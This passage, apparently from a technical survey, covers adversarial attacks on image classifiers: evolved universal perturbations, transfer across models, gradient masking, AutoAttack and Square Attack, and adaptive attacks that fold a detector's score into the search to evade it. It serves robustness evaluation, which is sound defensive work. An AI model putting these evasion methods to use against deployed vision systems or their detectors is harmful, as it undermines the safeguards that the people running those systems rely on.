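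In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) evolved such a pattern for ImageNet using a genetic algorithm with 50 candidates. A candidate's fitness was the share of a batch of 64 images that GoogLeNet misclassified, minus a penalty if the candidate's L2 norm exceeded a limit. The limit fell from 85 to 35 during the run, which favoured increasingly faint noise. The attack switched to a new batch every four generations to avoid overfitting the pattern to one set of 64 images.

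After 64 generations, the researchers tested the pattern on GoogLeNet and two networks that the search had never queried:

| Network | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (source) | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% |

Wang, Khosravy and colleagues conclude that the attack works across architectures. But the pattern did more damage to ResNet-50 than to GoogLeNet, the network it evolved on, which suggests a general sensitivity to noise more than a weakness that evolution found in GoogLeNet.

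In the first generation, the pattern already made GoogLeNet misclassify 33 of 64 images (51.56%), compared with 35 (54.69%) in the last. Evolution mainly made the noise fainter, reducing its norm from about 110 to about 40 while keeping the error rate high. This is an improvement, but without a test of random noise at that norm, it is still unclear how much of the damage to the other two networks came from evolution.

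*Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) evolves a single sequence of image filters, rather than noise, that raises a network's error rate across a whole dataset. An outer evolutionary algorithm chooses the filters and their order, and an inner one sets their strengths. The search optimises against one target model, so success on many images doesn't by itself show that the filters would fool another network.

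### Several source models

The more direct way to seek transfer is to attack several source models at once. The formula shows why this helps. Suppose the gradients of any two networks have a cosine of R because they all share one common direction, and otherwise have nothing in common. If an attacker adds up the gradients of k source models of equal length, the sum has the following cosine with the gradient of an unseen network:

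R / √(R + (1 − R)/k)

With R = 0.25, one source model gives 0.25 and four give 0.38. Even an unlimited number gives only 0.5, because the unseen network's gradient has a part that no other network shares. The benefit is smaller if some source models are near-copies of each other, since their individual parts do not cancel out.

Evidence from gradient attacks is consistent with this. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) cites earlier work in which increasing the number and the variety of source models each improved transfer. For their vehicle camouflage, Liu, Wang and colleagues started with the two detectors whose gradients had the lowest cosine similarity. They then added detectors one at a time, each time choosing the one whose highest similarity to any detector already chosen was lowest.

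Using several source models still doesn't guarantee success against transformers. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), MI-FGSM with four source models fooled the convolutional network VGG-19 on 78.9% of images, but the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B on only 29.9% and 33.9%. Using just two of the four models at each step gave almost the same success rates and took 3.1 minutes instead of 5.4. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), the adaptive ensemble attack AdaEA had an average success rate of 41.6% on eight convolutional networks and 30.8% on nine vision transformers.

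Evolution can use several models in the same way by adding up their scores. Nguyen and colleagues did this with three networks, and Wang, Khosravy and colleagues suggest it as a next step for universal perturbations. But an attacker who has the source models can usually compute their gradients, and so has little reason to evolve the change. Evolution is more useful if one of the models is a remote service or a random forest, or if the change itself has no useful gradient, as with the corners of a shadow or the order of filters.

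### Combining source models with queries

An attacker who can query the target can also make a source model more like it by training the source on the target's answers, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. The queries don't need to be realistic images. The attacker can choose inputs that reveal the target's decision boundary, so that adversarial examples made on the source are more likely to transfer. Kurakin and colleagues report transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset.

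They also point out a trade-off between training a substitute and running a gradient-free search on the target itself. Training a substitute takes many queries at the start, but the substitute can then make adversarial examples with few or no further queries, while a direct search needs more for each image. If training the substitute took 50,000 queries and a direct search took 500 per image, for example, the substitute would save queries only after 100 images, and only if its examples transferred reliably.

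Some attacks, such as LMOA and GreedyPixel, use a source model only to decide where to search. An evolutionary attack could instead include adversarial examples made on the source model in its first generation. Selection based on the target model's scores could then correct the parts of the perturbations that work only on the source.

### Architectures evolved to resist transfer

Evolution can also help the defender. In *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021) evolved networks to be less easily fooled by adversarial examples from a ResNet-34. Each candidate in the population was a network architecture, and mutation added, removed or edited its layers and connections.

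They trained every new network with the loss

classification loss + λ · average cos(g_new, g_ref)

where g_new and g_ref are the gradients of the new network and the ResNet-34 on the same image. Training therefore pushed the two gradients in different directions while the network learned to classify. The fitness was the lower of two accuracies: one on ordinary images and one on the ResNet-34's adversarial examples. A network could not score well by sacrificing either. The search ran for 50 generations with only four or five candidates.

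The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy. The middle column is for a second ResNet-34 trained with the same misalignment loss but not evolved.

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-34 | Misaligned ResNet-34 | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.40% | 80.82% | 81.09% |
| Adversarial, from the ordinary ResNet-34 | 23.10% | 42.90% | 54.12% |
| Adversarial, from ResNet-18 | 36.84% | 47.40% | 53.99% |
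| Adversarial, from VGG | 42.98% | 52.35% | 55.23% |
| Adversarial, from DenseNet | 36.67% | 48.44% | 53.93% |
| Adversarial, from SqueezeNet | 44.23% | 52.48% | 55.09% |

The ordinary ResNet-34 was the source of the images behind the 23.10% figure, so that figure does not measure transfer. The misaligned ResNet-34 is the better comparison, and the evolved network beat it by 11 percentage points on those images. On images from the other four networks, its lead was 2.6 to 6.6 points. The evolved network may have had an advantage, because its fitness seems to have used adversarial versions of the same test images.

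The misaligned ResNet-34 supports the gradient-based explanation. It has the same architecture as the ordinary ResNet-34 but was more accurate on adversarial examples from all four other networks. Because the alignment was changed during training, this result is stronger evidence than a correlation between alignment and transfer.

The case for evolving the architecture is weaker. When Operiano and colleagues repeated the search with a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and a simpler reference network, the best evolved network reached 63.56% on transferred examples, compared with 63.06% for the misaligned reference network without evolution.

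All these tests used adversarial examples made on other networks. An attacker with a network's weights could follow that network's own gradient, even if it points away from ResNet-34's, and a score-based attack could query the network directly.

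## What robustness evaluations should take from these attacks

A direct attack might have reduced the accuracy of Operiano and colleagues' evolved networks much further than transferred images did. Every measurement of robustness has a similar problem, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always an upper bound on the true figure. Gradient-free attacks are useful if they lower this bound or show that a gradient attack isn't working.

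### How a defence hides its gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on gradient masking, which had three causes:

- Shattered gradients come from a step with no useful derivative. If a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.1, then 0.53 and 0.54 both become 0.5, and the gradient is zero.
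- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in its treatment of the image, which makes the gradient differ from one run to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, through which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each type of gradient masking. For rounding, they used BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the rounding step had left the image unchanged. They averaged the gradient over many random draws for stochastic defences, and rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid long chains of computation. These attacks reduced robust accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences that masked their gradients, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for Defense-GAN. The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

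*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reached similar conclusions, partly by using a gradient-free attack called SPSA. SPSA randomly moves each pixel value up or down, queries the model with that change and with its opposite, and estimates the gradient from the difference between the two results. This is almost the same as NES with opposite pairs of samples. The table shows robust accuracy in the paper's replication of each original evaluation and under its strongest attack.

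| Defence | Dataset and ε | Original evaluation | Strongest attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Averaged gradients |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole defence |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 47% | PGD |

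Gradient-free search revealed weaknesses in JPEG compression and PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to make each input look more like the training images. The denoising network's developers had tested it with adversarial images made to attack the undefended network. Ordinary PGD was enough to defeat it once Uesato and colleagues included the denoiser in the gradient computation.

Athalye and colleagues also broke PixelDefend with a repaired gradient attack, which reduced its accuracy to 9% at almost the same ε. Gradient-free search had the advantage of needing no workaround for the defence's gradient. GenAttack likewise succeeded against JPEG compression and reduced colour levels without one. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and ZOO, and believe that the choice of gradient-free method is relatively unimportant. An evolutionary attack can therefore test for gradient masking, but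 so can many simpler methods.

### When a black-box attack wins

A white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and run any black-box attack, so having the weights cannot make the network harder to fool. If a black-box attack fools more of the same images within the same norm and budget, the white-box attack is failing.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 81.30%, whose robust accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack but 47.99% under Square Attack. The network's scores were so large that the gradient of the usual training loss was zero for almost every pixel value.

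Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 2 and 1. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its predictions, but the probability of the top class is then so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the others to 0. The loss no longer responds to small changes in the input, so its gradient is zero. With a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the gradient attack reduced the tested network's robust accuracy to 41.16%, lower than Square Attack did. Square Attack, a black-box attack, was therefore more useful for revealing the fault than for measuring robustness.

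The comparison doesn't identify the cause of the failure. The white-box attack may also have had too few steps, a poor step size or a bug.

Average success rates can also hide an attack's failures. If PGD fools a network on 50 of 100 images and a black-box attack fools it on 40, PGD looks better, but it may have failed on 15 of those 40. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends comparing attacks image by image. For the adversarially trained network in the table above, SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, as expected when a gradient attack works properly.

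### Why the reverse proves little

A white-box attack can outperform a black-box attack even when the gradient is misleading, because the black-box attack may be weak. Gradient-free attacks are less effective on large images, and defences can disrupt them too. Carlini and colleagues name randomised models as the most common obstacle, since a score that changes from query to query makes it hard to tell which candidate is better. A model that returns rounded or thresholded scores can also stop a score-based attack, so they recommend including a decision-based one.

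A single attack can fail to expose an overstated robustness claim, as happened with one randomised CIFAR-10 defence. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.39%, and its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 51.48%. Croce and Hein's version of Square Attack reduced accuracy only to 78.61%, although it averaged the score over 20 runs of the network before accepting a change. That result was well above the reported figure, but their full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 45.56%, which was below it.

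*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a more serious case, in which Square Attack was partly effective against single networks that masked their gradients but failed against simple randomised ensembles of them. By the paper's estimate, these ensembles come close to the best known robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in a standard test that includes Square Attack.

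Even without gradient masking, the gradient attack may be too weak. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), an adversarially trained network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks also reached similar losses on most images, so there was no sign of masking. But Croce and Hein later reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same network to 56.03%.

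### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce the number of evaluations that fail because of badly chosen settings. It has four parts, all with fixed settings:

1. APGD with the usual training loss.
2. APGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
3. FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that produces an error.
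4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with steps of 2ε, which let it explore most of the permitted region. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better images. It then continues from the best image found so far.

The loss in the second part is a variation on

DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

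where z_y is the score of the true class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. With the scores 5, 2 and 1, and the first class correct, this is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −300/400, which is the same.

AutoAttack, the standard test, includes Square Attack because APGD and FAB could both fail on a network with no useful gradient. Under Roith and colleagues' broad definition, Square Attack is a (1+1) evolution strategy, so the standard test already includes one.

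AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of its component attacks fools it. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, attack A fools 40 of them, and attack B fools 10 others. Robust accuracy is 60% under A alone, 90% under B alone, and 50% under both. A new attack is therefore valuable if it fools images that the others miss, even if its own success rate is low. This is also the best argument for adding an evolutionary attack. Dong and colleagues point out that a population can preserve several different kinds of attack, which may expose different weaknesses.

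### How often Square Attack changes the result

Croce and Hein's results for each part of AutoAttack give an upper bound on how much Square Attack added to the white-box parts. If a network keeps 60% accuracy under the best white-box part and 59% under all four parts together, Square Attack lowered accuracy by at most one further percentage point. It may have contributed less, because the other white-box parts can fool images that the best one misses. The table applies this calculation to 46 networks without random components.

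| Test | Networks | Most that Square Attack can have added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 25 | 0.00 to 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, ε = 0.031 | 3 | 0.02, 0.51 and 13.84 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 2 | 0.03 and 0.06 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 9 | 0.00 to 5.57 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, L2 | 6 | 0.00 |

For the ten most robust networks in the first row, the limit is 0.24 points, too little to change their order. The 13.84-point gap comes from a defence against which FAB failed on every image. The best gradient attack reduced that defence's accuracy to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four attacks combined to 18.50%.

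On MNIST, Square Attack did at least as well as every white-box attack tested with it on all nine networks. For one of them, robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%. The best white-box attack reduced that network's accuracy to 94.88%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 93.97%, much closer to the true value.

These networks date from 2020 or earlier. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking based on AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. There seems to be no published count of how often Square Attack changes the result for the models now in the ranking. *Less is more* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues) studied what each part of AutoAttack contributes, but on only four highly robust models.

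Square Attack probably has little effect on the RobustBench ranking because of the benchmark's entry rules. RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, and defences that run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues introduced these rules because such defences often make standard attacks fail without improving robustness much. The rules also exclude many of the defences for which a gradient-free attack would matter most. A small contribution on RobustBench is therefore no reason to leave Square Attack out when testing a new defence.

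### Testing in both L0 and L-infinity

RobustBench ranks networks on their robustness to L-infinity and L2 attacks and to common image corruptions such as noise, but not to L0 attacks. In *Adversarial robustness assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2022) argue that an evaluation needs both L0 and L-infinity attacks. They used evolutionary search for both so that the same test would also work on models without gradients.

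The evaluation covered seven networks and three defended versions of ResNet, using 100 CIFAR-10 images. The L0 attack extends the one-pixel attack to several pixels. The L-infinity attack searches over all 3,072 colour values. The paper attributes the success rates in the table to CMA-ES.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | 1 pixel | 10 pixels | L-infinity, 1/255 | L-infinity, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
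| WideResNet | 95.12% | 11% | 94% | 15% | 100% |
| DenseNet | 94.54% | 9% | 78% | 23% | 74% |
| ResNet | 92.67% | 12% | 85% | 33% | 83% |
| Network in Network | 90.87% | 18% | 90% | 11% | 92% |
| AllConv | 88.46% | 11% | 77% | 9% | 75% |
| CapsNet | 79.03% | 21% | 57% | 13% | 97% |
| LeNet | 73.57% | 58% | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 87.11% | 22% | 86% | 3% | 57% |
| ResNet, total variance minimisation | 47.55% | 16% | 24% | 4% | 14% |
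| ResNet, feature squeezing | 92.37% | 17% | 78% | 26% | 74% |

Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the larger L-infinity attack from 83% to 57%, but had no visible effect on the ten-pixel attack. CapsNet, which has an unusual architecture, was the hardest of the undefended networks to fool with ten pixels but one of the easiest to fool with L-infinity attacks. Even when the two attacks had similar success rates, they fooled partly different images. On the undefended ResNet, about 17% of the images were vulnerable to only one of the two larger attacks.

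Kotyan and Vargas chose CMA-ES after comparing it with differential evolution on ResNet and CapsNet. CMA-ES did better in all eight L-infinity comparisons and used about 39,000 evaluations per image, while differential evolution used 307,000. Differential evolution did better in six of the eight L0 comparisons, though they describe the L0 result as a draw. With one pixel, differential evolution fooled ResNet on 24% of images, while CMA-ES fooled it on 12%. The L0 figures for CapsNet in the main results table match those for differential evolution, so the table seems to mix the two methods.

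The comparison with gradient attacks is harder to accept. Kotyan and Vargas conclude that their CMA-ES attack is more accurate than existing ones, as it fooled the undefended ResNet on 77% of images at ε = 5/255, while PGD reached only 55% at 8/255. Their PGD runs were probably faulty, because APGD fooled an undefended WideResNet on every CIFAR-10 image at 4/255 in Wang and colleagues' tests. Kotyan and Vargas also give no random-search baseline, and with 100 images a difference of 10 points could easily be chance.

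The argument against L2 relies on an image that a small L2 change supposedly made unrecognisable. The change has an L2 norm of 356 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or 1.4 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. RobustBench's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so the example does not show that L2 tests at the usual budget are misleading. The evidence supports adding an L0 test much more strongly than it supports dropping L2.

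### What to report

To make the results of an evolutionary attack comparable with others, a study should report:

- whether the attack used weights, scores or only labels, and what the attacker knew about the defence
- the norm, and success rates at several budgets
- the query limit, and how many queries the attack used
- how many attacks failed, and whether the average query count includes them
- the number of random seeds, and how much the results varied between them
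- the result of a random search with the same starting pattern, budget and query limit
- transfer rates, separately from the success rates of direct attacks

Testing an attack at several values of ε can reveal errors in an evaluation. The success rate should never fall as ε grows, and it should reach 100% when there is no limit on the change. Square Attack's results in Lapid and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests fail this check because its success rate falls as ε grows. One-step attacks also should not beat attacks that take many steps. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found that FGSM did better than 100 steps of PGD in the published evaluation of a defence called Sabre. The evaluation also left out gradient-free attacks and random noise. Fixing one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence.

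A random baseline needs many attempts, and Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random patterns per image. If these patterns cause the model to misclassify images on which a gradient attack did not succeed, the gradient attack has failed.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on how a study combines runs with different random seeds. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images in each of three runs, but on 46 different images in total. The average robust accuracy is 60%, which describes a typical run of the attack. The network's robust accuracy on these images is at most 54%, because the attack succeeded on 46 of them at least once. A study that reports this combined figure should count the queries from all three runs.

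Robustness evaluations should report results for transferred images separately, because their success depends on the source model as well as the target. A fair comparison also requires the controls described in the previous section.

In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) usefully list the settings for each attack, so a reader can work out that NES used 6,000 samples for each colour image (200 steps of 30 samples). However, they ran the white-box attacks on whole test sets and the black-box attacks on 1,000 random images, so anyone looking for gradient masking should compare the attacks only on those 1,000 images.

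### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

Dong and colleagues review evaluation from the perspectives of trustworthy AI and evolutionary search. Researchers in evolutionary search commonly compare algorithms by fixing the number of queries and measuring how good the result is (fixed-budget analysis), or by fixing a target result and counting the queries needed to reach it (fixed-target analysis).

Suppose attack A fools 50% of images within 500 queries and 70% within 10,000, while attack B fools 30% within 500, 50% within 1,500 and 95% within 10,000. A is better with a budget of 500 queries, and B is better with 10,000. A reaches 50% with a third as many queries as B, but only B reaches 90% within 10,000. A curve of success rate against queries shows all of these differences, much of which would be lost in an average query count over successful attacks.

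The fairness of both kinds of analysis depends on the conditions under which the attacks are tested. In tests by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack improved greatly once it had the same source models as its rival, which shows how much unequal starting information can affect results. *AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient attacks under common conditions but leaves gradient-free attacks to future work.

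### Why adaptive attacks are still necessary

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it targets. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that flags images to which an image generator assigns a low probability. When set to flag 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples made by PGD. After they added the detector's measure of unlikeliness to the loss, so that PGD searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, the detector caught none of the new examples.

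An evolutionary attack can adapt in the same way by including the detector's suspicion score in its fitness function, even if the detector has no gradient. Suppose the attack minimises the sum of the margin and the suspicion score. Candidate A has a margin of −0.2 and a suspicion score of 0.9, so its fitness is 0.7. Candidate B has a margin of −0.1 and a suspicion score of 0.1, so its fitness is 0.0. Both fool the classifier. An attack that used only the margin would select A, but this one selects B because the detector is less likely to flag it.

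In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they conclude that designing such attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Adding a genetic algorithm or a particle swarm with default settings would make that test more varied, but evaluators would still have to study how each defence works and adapt the attack to it.
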